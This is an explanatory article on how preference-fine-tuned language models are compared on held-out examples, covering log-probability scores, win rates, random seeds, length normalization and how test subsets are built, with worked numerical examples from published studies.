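# Comparing Fine-Tuned Language Models on Held-Out Preference Examples: Evaluation Data, Decoding Settings and Random Seeds

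## What is compared when two models are tested on the same held-out preferences?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people, or AI systems standing in for people, have preferred to other answers. Researchers who propose a new method usually train one model with it and another with an older method, then test both on preferences that were not used to train either model. They often publish the result as a single number, such as the new model "winning" 54% of the time. That number depends on which preferences are in the test, how the two models generated their answers, who judged those answers, and chance events during training. The winner can change when the same team repeats the comparison on a different set of prompts.

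### Policies, preference examples and held-out sets

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt.

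Suppose a prompt asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the answer is the three tokens "It is closed".

| Token | Probability given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| closed | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 (product) | −2.30 (sum) |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of the answer is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Researchers work with the sum because the product for an answer of several hundred tokens is too small for a computer to handle reliably. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the answer. (In practice the sum often includes one more token, a marker that ends the answer.)

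A preference example is a prompt with two stored answers, one labelled preferred and one labelled rejected. The labels can come from scores or from direct comparisons. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues built their examples from UltraFeedback, which has several scored answers to each prompt. They labelled the highest-scoring answer preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. In HelpSteer3, another public dataset, human annotators compare two answers and state how strong their preference is.

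Preference fine-tuning starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. Others first train a reward model, a separate network that gives answers a numerical score, and then train the policy (the model being fine-tuned) to write answers that score well. Many methods of both kinds keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measure the policy's changes against it. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Because there is no set of correct answers to check against, researchers use more preferences to evaluate the result.

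The held-out preferences must be new to the policy. A test on the training pairs would mostly measure how closely the policy had fitted them. Examples used to choose among checkpoints (saved states of the model from different points in training) are also unsuitable, because picking the checkpoint with the best score partly selects for luck on those examples. Tamine and colleagues therefore split their data twice. They set aside 10% for the final test, then used three quarters of the rest for training and one quarter for picking checkpoints. Only the 10% is strictly held out, since it played no part in training or in the choice of a checkpoint.

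### Two routes of comparison

One way to use a held-out example is to score its stored answers. The researcher runs each policy over the prompt followed by the preferred answer, adds up the answer's token log-probabilities, and does the same for the rejected answer. The policy's preference gap is the first total minus the second. If a policy gives the preferred answer about the museum a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the log-probabilities are −2.30 and −3.91 and the gap is 1.61, so the policy finds the preferred answer five times as probable. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, call this gap the log-margin. The policies don't generate any text, and no judge is needed because the labels already record which answer is preferred.

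The other method uses only the prompts. Each policy generates its own answer, and a judge (a person, a language model or a reward model) decides which answer is better. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer, with a tie usually counted as half a win.

A policy needs a decoding rule to turn its probabilities into the tokens of an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, after a number called the temperature has sharpened the distribution (below 1) or flattened it (above 1). A seed is a number that initializes a program's random number generator. The training seed controls the random choices made in training, such as the order of the data, and the sampling seed controls those made when the finished policy writes its answers.

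In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) measured both win rate and preference gap on the same 425 examples, drawn at random from each dataset's test set. For the win rate, GPT-4-Turbo compared each policy's answers with those of a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They computed the preference gap on the stored answers and call it deterministic, whereas the win rate varies with decoding and with the judge. Rescoring a finished policy on the same examples does give the same gap, apart from rounding, but retraining the policy changes it. The policy might also never write the stored answers itself, so the two measures can disagree without either being wrong.

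### One comparison from start to finish

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested several variants of DPO against DPO itself and described the procedure in enough detail to follow. One of the existing variants they retrained, γ-PO, sets a separate target margin between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

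Both policies start from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and train on HelpSteer3, which has 36,299 usable comparisons. Training lasts 150 updates of 128 pairs each, or 19,200 pairs in total. This is a little over half the pool, so the random shuffle determines which comparisons a policy trains on as well as their order. γ-PO adds more randomness because its targets depend on a store of past values that initially holds eight random numbers. The team trained each policy once, with seed 42.

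For the test, they drew two non-overlapping panels of 400 and 800 prompts from the dataset's official validation split, using a different seed for each. Both policies generated answers with greedy decoding, up to 512 new tokens. A fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then scored each answer separately. γ-PO won a prompt if its answer scored more than a millionth of a point higher than DPO's, and smaller differences counted as ties.

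With the 1-billion-parameter model, γ-PO won 47.25% of the time against DPO on the 400 prompts and 54.56% on the 800 prompts. The checkpoints, decoding and judge were the same, so the change of winner came from the prompts. When the team repeated the comparison starting from an 8-billion-parameter model, the winner changed in the opposite direction, with γ-PO winning 53.63% on the 400 prompts and 49.81% on the 800. The shift on the 1-billion-parameter model is the largest in the paper's two main results tables and is not typical. Of the 22 win rates against DPO that those tables give for both sets of prompts, 20 moved by less than four points.

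How the 400 verdicts are combined into one number also affects the comparison. On the panel where γ-PO lost to DPO more often than it won, its average reward score was 0.119 higher than DPO's, although the answers and the judge were the same. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

The table lists the decisions and the random draws in a comparison of this kind.

| Stage | What the researchers choose | What chance decides | Route |
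|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Method, data, number of updates, number of runs | Starting values of newly added weights, order of the data, draws inside the method | Both |
| Examples | Dataset, filters, number of examples | Which eligible examples end up in the test | Both |
| Score | Preference gap on stored answers, or verdicts on new ones | Nothing | Both |
| Decoding | Greedy or sampled, temperature, length limit | The tokens, if the policy samples | New answers |
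| Judging | Person, language model or reward model; rule for ties | The verdict, if the judge is a person or samples its output | New answers |
| Aggregation | Share of wins or average score; average over runs or largest difference between runs | Nothing | Both |

Data noise is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a finite sample of examples, and it is present even when nothing else is random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models, with no randomness in their answers, that correctly answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions. With 100 other questions from the same source, each score would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two is no evidence that one model is better.

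Generation noise, which Wang calls prediction noise, is the uncertainty that comes from sampling different answers to the same prompt. It varies a good deal between tests. Lambert reports figures from the developers of the open model Olmo 3, who ran 14 models three times on each of several benchmarks. The standard deviation of a model's scores averaged 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares written answers, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge.

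A language-model judge that samples its verdicts adds noise, which researchers can remove by having it decode greedily. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, the developers did this and ran each model three times, changing only the random seed, so any remaining variation came from the models' answers. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point.

### Two runs of one method also differ

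Most comparisons leave out the random variation between training runs. To claim that method B beats method A by three points, researchers need to know how much the scores of two runs of method A would differ. If those scores also differ by three points, the comparison doesn't show that method B is better.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe spending weeks adjusting the data and schedule for a model that reasons in Greek, and attributing each change in the test score to what they had altered. They then trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small adapter matrices they were training. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Decoding was greedy and the questions were fixed, so the whole 7.7-point spread came from training. The largest effect of data or recipe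 they had measured was 6.3 points. In their words, they had been reporting differences "finer than our ruler could resolve". The one low score was enough to undo their earlier conclusions, though three runs are too few to show how often such a drop happens.

The previous example used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Scores also vary between runs in preference training. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two runs of a preference method called KTO that had the same starting point, data and test questions. On questions of one length, they scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. Two runs of another method, SimPO, differed by two points on those questions. Overall, the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%, while both SimPO runs scored 57.2%. SimPO's overall lead of about eight points is much larger than the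 spread within either method, which suggests a real difference between the methods, though two runs of each is thin support.

Many reported improvements would not pass this check. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds for each, and tested them on school mathematics. DPO averaged 49.76%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. The best variant scored 4.12 points higher, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of variants tested. Only one variant differed significantly from DPO, and it did worse.

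All three of these studies scored answers against a key. Khorasani and colleagues used judged preferences instead, and their tables list DPO at exactly 50.00% because the DPO policy is compared with its own saved answers. A second DPO run with another seed would write different answers and win a different share of the prompts, but that share is unknown because they trained only one run per method. They state that their confidence intervals are conditional on the trained checkpoints, so the intervals cover data noise but not variation from training. Tamine and colleagues did measure variation between seeds, on stored answers. They call the average discrepancy between runs that differ only in their seed the retraining floor.

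A company choosing between two finished models can ignore the variation between training runs, because the models already exist and testing them on more prompts will settle which is better. The variation does matter for a claim about which training method is better. Lambert points out that developers can reduce evaluation noise by testing a checkpoint again, whereas they can benefit from training variation by training with several seeds and keeping the strongest model. A team that does this for its own method but trains the rival only once may well end up with the better model, but it will have learned very little about which method is better.

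## What does scoring the stored answers measure, and what does it miss?

Scoring the stored answers removes the decoding rule and the judge from a comparison. Researchers still have to turn the log-probabilities into a verdict, and they use several methods that can give different verdicts on the same pair. A policy can also score well on the stored answers but write bad answers of its own.

### Four scores from the same log-probabilities

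The simplest score is the preference gap, and ranking accuracy is the share of examples on which the gap is positive or zero. Both are affected by length, because every extra token adds another negative number to an answer's total log-probability. A long answer therefore usually has a lower total than a short one, whatever its quality. Length-normalized ranking accuracy corrects for this by dividing each total by the answer's number of tokens before comparing the two answers.

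Reward accuracy compares the policy's gap with the reference model's gap instead of with zero. It comes from the training objective of DPO. If g is the policy's gap on a pair and g_ref is the reference model's, the DPO loss on that pair is

loss = −ln σ(β(g − g_ref)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that researchers often set to 0.1. At the start of training, g equals g_ref, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as g rises above g_ref, whether or not g is positive. An answer's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the policy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the larger implicit reward.

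Suppose a policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 over 100 tokens and the rejected answer −115 over 80 tokens, while the reference model gives them −124 and −112.

| Score | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, total | −120 | −115 | −5 |
| Policy, per token | −1.20 | −1.44 | +0.24 |
| Reference model, total | −124 | −112 | −12 |
| Policy minus reference model | +4 | −3 | +7 |

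The policy gets this pair wrong by ranking accuracy, because at temperature 1 it would generate the rejected answer about 150 times as often as the preferred one. It gets the pair right by reward accuracy, because that ratio was about 160,000 under the reference model and training greatly reduced it. The per-token score is also positive, but little of that is due to training. The reference model's per-token averages were already −1.24 for the preferred answer and −1.40 for the rejected one, so length-normalized accuracy would have counted the pair as correct before training.

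Reward accuracy shows whether training moved the policy in the right direction, while ranking accuracy shows which of the two answers the policy is more likely to write. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users get answers from the policy itself and not from its ratio to the reference model. They also report length-normalized accuracy, but warn that it may mean little because it's unclear how to sample answers according to per-token averages.

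The reference model matters less when comparing two policies. Suppose a second policy has a gap of +1 on the same pair. The raw gaps are −5 and +1, and the gaps relative to the reference model are +7 and +13, so the difference is 6 either way. In general, (g_A − g_ref) − (g_B − g_ref) = g_A − g_B, so a shared reference model cancels on every example and in every average. (For the same reason, the discrepancy between two policies needs no reference model.) The reference model does not cancel in the accuracies, which depend on whether each gap is above a threshold. Both policies get this pair right by reward accuracy, but only the second does by ranking accuracy.

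Two models' accuracies are hard to compare when researchers score the models differently. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating video advertisements, scores a DPO policy by implicit reward and a model with only supervised fine-tuning by plain likelihood. Average accuracy is 50.18% for the fine-tuned model and 57.41% for the DPO policy, but some of that difference may come from the different scoring methods. If the fine-tuned model was also the reference model, as is usual, its implicit rewards are all zero and its reward accuracy is 50% by construction (with half credit for ties). The 57.41% then shows that, in more than half of the pairs, training raised the preferred answer's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. Researchers would need the DPO policy's plain ranking accuracy to tell whether it is now more likely to write the preferred answers.

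### Why so many rankings stay wrong

Chen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, as was widely believed in 2024. They used open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, and sampled 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, among them crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot replies and Reddit posts ranked partly by upvotes. Most of the preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of the examples. The clear exception was a synthetic dataset, on which the same models reached 75% to 80%, or more than 90% in most cases after length normalization.

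On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which a random ordering does 4.2% of the time. The figures for this dataset, which lie between 1.2% and 3.5%, should be compared with that rate.

In one dataset, the AlpacaFarm validation examples, several people had judged each pair, so the team could calculate how well a perfectly trained model would do. They call this idealized ranking accuracy.

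| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealized (median) | Length-normalized accuracy | Idealized, length-normalized (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Without length normalization, all four models do worse than chance. Length explains much of this, since preferred answers tend to be longer. In an extreme example from another dataset, a user asking about VPN services decides to look up some reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on choosing a provider, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability is 457.6 higher for the short reply. Dividing log-probabilities by length brings the four models to just above 50%, which is still poor.

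The idealized figures come from a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss exactly. If α is the share of people who prefer the preferred answer, that policy's gap is

g* = g_ref + (1/β) ln(α / (1 − α)).

Perfect training therefore adds an amount that depends on how far people agree. In the worked example, g_ref is −12. If three quarters of people choose the preferred answer and β is 0.1, perfect training adds 11.0 and leaves the gap at −1.0, so even the ideal policy ranks the pair wrongly. If four fifths choose it, training adds 13.9, so the gap becomes positive and the ranking is correct. Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of examples on which g* is positive. Because β was unknown for many models, the team tried five values between 0.01 and 10, and the table shows the medians.

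The difference between the actual and idealized accuracies, which Chen and colleagues call the alignment gap, runs from 19 to 59 points. It probably overstates how badly the training went. The formula describes a model trained perfectly on the test pairs themselves, whereas these models had to generalize from their training data. The estimates of α also come from only four people per pair, and the team treated a unanimous vote as almost complete agreement in the population. If 80% of people prefer an answer, four random raters will all choose it 41% of the time, so people may be more divided on many of these pairs than the formula assumes.

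The team's own training runs are better evidence about DPO, because the training data are known. The team trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, with three seeds each, and tracked the rankings of individual training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings had become correct when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because training widened gaps that already had the right sign.

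The loss on a pair can fall substantially without correcting the ranking. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, with a gap of −c, the policy ranks it correctly only when the loss falls to −ln σ(βc) or lower. In the worked example, c is 12 and the threshold is 0.26. The policy's loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, a drop of more than 40%, but the ranking is still wrong. The larger the reference model's error, the further the loss must fall, and for a pair like the VPN example it would have to come very close to zero.

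### Better rankings can come with worse answers

A low ranking accuracy would matter less if it tracked the quality of the answers a model writes, but the two can move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate at successive checkpoints of a Pythia 2.8B model during one epoch of DPO. GPT-4 determined the win rate by comparing the policy's answers to 500 prompts with the reference model's. Early in training, while the policy's weights were still close to their starting values, the two measures rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. This wasn't ordinary overfitting, because the test loss was still falling.

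In a second experiment, they trained nine models, each with the reference model's part of the loss multiplied by a different factor between 0 and 2. With factors of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. They suggest that a policy far from its reference model may lose some of the general writing ability it acquired in pretraining, but they call this speculation, and the experiments don't isolate the cause. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the point at which the two measures diverge could be quite different for a modern model.

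Two later papers provide related evidence, though neither repeats the experiment. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests several variants of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. DPO-PoP-Random classified fewer held-out pairs correctly than DPO-PoP-Iter but had the best overall score for generated answers. The paper measures reward accuracy, so the mismatch between accuracy and the quality of generated answers isn't limited to ranking accuracy.

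In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) constructed a more extreme case. Each prompt describes a network of points, and a correct answer is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its reward accuracy on new pairs averaged 99.3% over three seeds. When it had to write routes itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

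They also proved that a large gap in reward need not make correct answers common. Every correct answer can have an implicit reward at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ equal to 1 and β equal to 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If correct answers started with a total probability of one in a trillion, that increase would still produce one only about once in 45 million attempts. Everyday chat prompts are easier, because most models can already write an acceptable reply. The experiment shows that near-perfect reward accuracy is compatible with useless output, but it doesn't establish how often that happens in ordinary preference training.

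### Is win rate the only valid measure?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) go further in *Preference learning made easy* and argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. Their setting has a distribution of prompts, a policy, an opponent that answers the same prompts, and, for any two answers, the probability that people prefer the first.

Preference consistency applies when there is one prompt and the policy and its opponent each always give one fixed answer. The policy's score must then rise with the probability that people prefer its answer. Prevalence consistency requires the evaluation to weight outcomes by how often they occur. If a policy behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the first model's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

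Any policy is a mixture of single answers, so prevalence consistency lets us break its score down into comparisons between one answer and another. Preference consistency then requires the score of each comparison to be h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer and h is some increasing function. The evaluation must therefore be the average of h(p) over prompts, the policy's answers and the opponent's answers. When h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

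Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy fail because they weight every stored pair equally, even if the policy would rarely write either answer. Zhang and Ranganath illustrate the problem with three possible answers, of which A is better than B and both are far better than C. The stored pairs contain only A and B. Suppose the reference model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the trained policy writes A 2% of the time, B 1% and C 97%. The policy makes A twice as probable as B, up from 1.5 times in the reference model, so its ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are both 100% even though 97% of its answers are C.

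Something milder seems to occur in practice. Chen and colleagues cite several reports that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, which means the lost probability must have gone to other texts. The gap doesn't show this. If both of the policy's totals in the worked example fell by another 10, to −130 and −125, each answer would be about 22,000 times less probable, but the gap would still be −5. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would show the fall, but not where the probability went.

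The argument is valid, but its conditions already contain most of its conclusion. Requiring an evaluation to be an average over the answers a policy writes rules out every score on stored answers. It also rules out other things a developer may care about, such as the worst answer in a thousand or how varied the answers are, because neither is a simple average over single answers. Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what preference data alone can support, and a developer with such concerns is adding a further value judgement.

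Someone who accepts both conditions still has to choose h and an opponent, and that choice can change which model wins. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard assumption that the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. Under this assumption, a policy's average reward is a kind of win rate with a particular h. Win rate and average reward gave different winners on one of Khorasani and colleagues' sets of prompts, and the theorem doesn't determine which result should count.

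The win rate that researchers measure also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem concerns the preferences of the people who supplied the data and the answers that the policy gives in use. In practice, a language model usually judges the answers instead of those people, and the test may use a different decoding rule from the one that users get.

Imai and colleagues argue for a deterministic score partly because the labels behind the preference gap come directly from people, so researchers can average the gap separately for each group of annotators. The PRISM dataset has labels from more than 1,500 annotators and records their age, gender, education and employment. For a DPO-trained Llama model, education groups with few annotators tended to have smaller gaps than the overall average, which mostly reflects the larger groups. A win rate from GPT-4-Turbo could not have shown this,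 because it reflects that model's preferences on every answer instead of the annotators' preferences.

Their paper also reports different win rates in its main results and its appendix for what appear to be the same settings, without explaining why. This discrepancy is a reason to use a more stable measure.

| Setting | Method | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 51.09% | 58.67% |
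| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | MixDPO (Gamma) | 62.29% | 64.00% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.29% | 69.63% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | MixDPO (LogNormal) | 71.65% | 65.32% |

The paper's headline improvement on PRISM is 11.2 points, but its appendix reports 5.3. On Anthropic HH, MixDPO goes from leading by 2.4 points to trailing by 4.3. The log-probabilities that a fixed policy assigns to fixed answers would not change like this.

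The gap is stable, but as Imai and colleagues say, it doesn't capture how good the generated answers are. Pairs of very different length can also dominate an average of raw gaps, because their gaps can be in the hundreds. Zhang and Ranganath are right that researchers need some form of win rate, however noisy, to claim that one method produces better answers. The gap is better suited to finding out what training did to the policy, including whether it served some annotators less well than others.

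### The score depends on the wording of the stored answers

A policy that has learned a preference should also apply it to answers that express the same content in different words. Researchers have tested this by using a DPO policy's implicit reward as a reward model and comparing it with an explicit reward model, which scores each answer with an extra output layer.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models, each on one of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B, with three seeds. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52.4% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 95.2% of the experiments. The differences were moderate,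 with the implicit model's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

The difference also affected the answers of models trained with these scores. Lin and colleagues used each kind of score to label new training pairs for a Gemma 2B model. After two rounds of training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.86% with the explicit labels and 11.13% with the implicit ones.

Razin and colleagues investigated which kinds of change make the implicit reward less accurate. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models and three seeds, then tested them on paraphrased or translated UltraFeedback answers. The implicit reward was usually less accurate than the explicit one on these answers. On mathematics and code, where the subject changed, it did as well or better. Lin and colleagues' result therefore seems to have more to do with unfamiliar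 wording than with unfamiliar topics.

This happens because an explicit reward model scores a learned representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is instead a sum over the specific tokens in the answer. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that a training step that raises the implicit reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A policy's reward accuracy therefore depends partly on what it has learned about quality and partly on how closely the wording of the stored answers resembles its training data. Two policies that have learned people's preferences equally well could score differently because one trained on answers closer in style to the test answers.

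*RMGAP* (2026), a recent benchmark, reports an accuracy of only 55.38% for the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO, against 69.97% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong explicit reward model. The two models were developed separately, so the 15-point gap can't be attributed to the type of reward alone.

### A steady average can hide changes on individual pairs

Accuracy also loses information by reducing each pair to right or wrong. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, to see how much of the first it would retain. The second stage of training used the first-stage policy as its reference, but they measured reward accuracy after each stage against the original model so that the scores would be comparable.

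In one experiment, the model learned to prefer harmless answers and then helpful ones, using data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward accuracy on 1,000 held-out harmlessness pairs was 95.6% after the first stage and 95.9% after the second. Between the two stages, the per-token gap rose on 71.8% of the pairs and fell or stayed the same on the rest. The average rise was greatest, at 0.151, in the quarter of pairs that started with the largest gaps, compared with 0.032 in the quarter that started with the smallest. Accuracy barely changed because the model already ranked most of these pairs correctly.

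In another run, the order was reversed. After training on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, the model's reward accuracy on helpfulness fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, while its average reference-relative score on the same pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Large gains on some pairs must have outweighed small losses on many others. A researcher who reported only the average would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about helpfulness from one who reported only the accuracy.

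The overall results look steadier than the individual pairs partly because they use different scores. Bhandari and colleagues calculate accuracy from total log-probabilities relative to the reference model, but their pair-level analysis uses per-token gaps with no reference model, so the two can move in opposite directions. When the model learned to prefer more detailed answers and then more coherent ones, reward accuracy on the detail pairs fell from 86.1% to 80.1%, but the per-token gap rose on 60.9% of them. Differences in answer length could produce such a result. If both answers in a pair lose 0.01 in log-probability per token, a preferred answer of 300 tokens loses 3 in total and a rejected one of 100 tokens loses 1. The total gap then shrinks by 2, while the per-token gap stays the same.

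Bhandari and colleagues used a single seed, 42, so some of the changes on individual pairs may be no larger than the variation between seeds that a retraining floor measures.

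## Which held-out examples should be used?

When Khorasani and colleagues compared small models, a new set of prompts was enough to change the winner. Researchers can't remove this dependence on the examples, but they can choose them before seeing any results, keep them out of training, and say what kind of prompts they represent.

### Split by prompt, then fix the subset

Assigning whole prompts to either training or testing keeps test prompts, and information about their labels, out of the training set. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 prompts with four answers each, which makes up to six pairs per prompt. If a researcher builds all six pairs and sends a random 10% of the pairs to the test set, the chance that a held-out pair's five sibling pairs also miss the training set is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Nearly every test prompt would then also be a training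 prompt. The labels would leak too, because a policy that has learned from training pairs that answer A beats B and B beats C needs to learn very little more to rank A above C.

Mixtures of datasets need the same care, because the same prompt can appear in several of them. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs from sources that include UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. They had to discard 2,245 of 24,806 candidate pairs (9%) so that no test prompt appeared in another split. They also averaged the results within each prompt before averaging over prompts, so that prompts with many pairs didn't get more weight.

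Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test examples can inflate that score substantially. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% and a researcher measures each on 500 examples. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 3.4 points too high on average. The actual inflation is smaller because the checkpoints are tested on the same examples and resemble each other, but it grows with the number of candidates. New methods often have extra settings to tune, which adds candidates. *TPO* (2026), a variant of DPO designed for unfamiliar data, has a setting that its developers pick from five values. If a researcher tuned such a setting on the test examples and left the older method at its defaults, the new method would have an unfair advantage.

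Every model should be tested on the same subset, and researchers should publish a list of its prompts or of identifiers computed from their text. A random seed and sample size may not be enough to rebuild the subset, since removing one row before a shuffle can change which rows are selected. UltraFeedback, for example, circulates in several versions with different rows. A length filter that drops examples over 2,048 tokens also keeps different examples for models with different tokenizers, so researchers should apply it once, with one tokenizer, before selecting the subset.

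### A worked case with nine sources

Tamine and colleagues wanted to know how much each part of UltraFeedback contributes to a trained model. They divided the dataset into nine sources, including ChatGPT conversations shared by users (ShareGPT), questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and four parts of FLAN, a collection of language tasks. They made only one pair per prompt, so splitting the data by pair also split it by prompt, unless the same prompt text appeared twice.

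They shuffled the data once with a fixed seed, held out 10%, and split the rest 75/25 between training and checkpoint selection within each source. From the held-out 10%, they kept at most 256 examples per source, combined them, and drew 512. They used the same 512 examples for every model, source order and repeated run, so differences between policies' gaps could not come from differences in the examples.

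The cap of 256 changes what the average represents. The table shows its estimated effect, based on Cui and colleagues' sampling numbers, a TruthfulQA size of about 800 questions, and the assumption that every other source has at least 256 held-out examples.

| Source | Held out | Kept after cap | Share before cap | Share after cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 2,000 | 256 | 31% | 12% |
| Evol-Instruct | 1,000 | 256 | 16% | 12% |
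| UltraChat | 1,000 | 256 | 16% | 12% |
| FLAN, step-by-step reasoning | 300 | 256 | 5% | 12% |
| TruthfulQA | 80 | 80 | 1% | 4% |
| Other four sources together | 2,020 | 1,024 | 32% | 48% |

Suppose method B leads method A by 6 points on ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and trails by 4 points on the other sources. In natural proportions, those three sources make up 62.5% of the test set, and B leads by 2.3 points overall. After the cap, they make up 36%, and B trails by 0.4 points.

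The natural average describes a typical UltraFeedback prompt, while the capped one is closer to describing a typical source. Roughly equal weights suit a study that compares sources, although Tamine and colleagues left the training sets at their natural sizes, so their policies learned from one mixture and took the test on another. A researcher who has the result for each source can recover the natural average:

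natural average = Σ (N_s / N) × m_s

Here m_s is the average result on source s, N_s is the number of examples from s in the full dataset, and N is the total. The corrected figure is noisier because only about 62 of the 512 examples come from ShareGPT, and they would carry 31% of the weight.

Tamine and colleagues kept the checkpoint that had raised the per-token gap on the largest share of checkpoint-selection pairs, relative to the model at the start of that training stage, whereas they used total log-probabilities in the final test. The selected checkpoint may therefore not be the best by the final measure, but this matters little as long as every run follows the same rule.

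### The ready-made split

Many researchers use an existing split. The "binarized" version of UltraFeedback has one pair per prompt, with about 61,100 training examples and a test split of 2,000 called test_prefs. Its developers built it to train the chat model Zephyr. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) both report that the preferred answer is the one with the highest GPT-4 score and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. The rejected answer is therefore the second best of four in about a third of the pairs. Tamine and colleagues always used the worst answer as the rejected one, so their pairs should be easier to rank, and accuracies from the two designs aren't comparable.

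Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used test_prefs in *DDO-RM* to compare DPO with a new method that also learns from a reward model's scores. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, three times with each method. They scored answers by average log-probability per token, so their "pair accuracy" is a length-normalized ranking accuracy.

| Seed | DPO | DDO-RM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 52.85% | 54.10% | 1.25 |
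| 13 | 52.05% | 56.30% | 4.25 |
| 3407 | 52.25% | 57.65% | 5.40 |
| Average | 52.38% | 56.02% | 3.64 |

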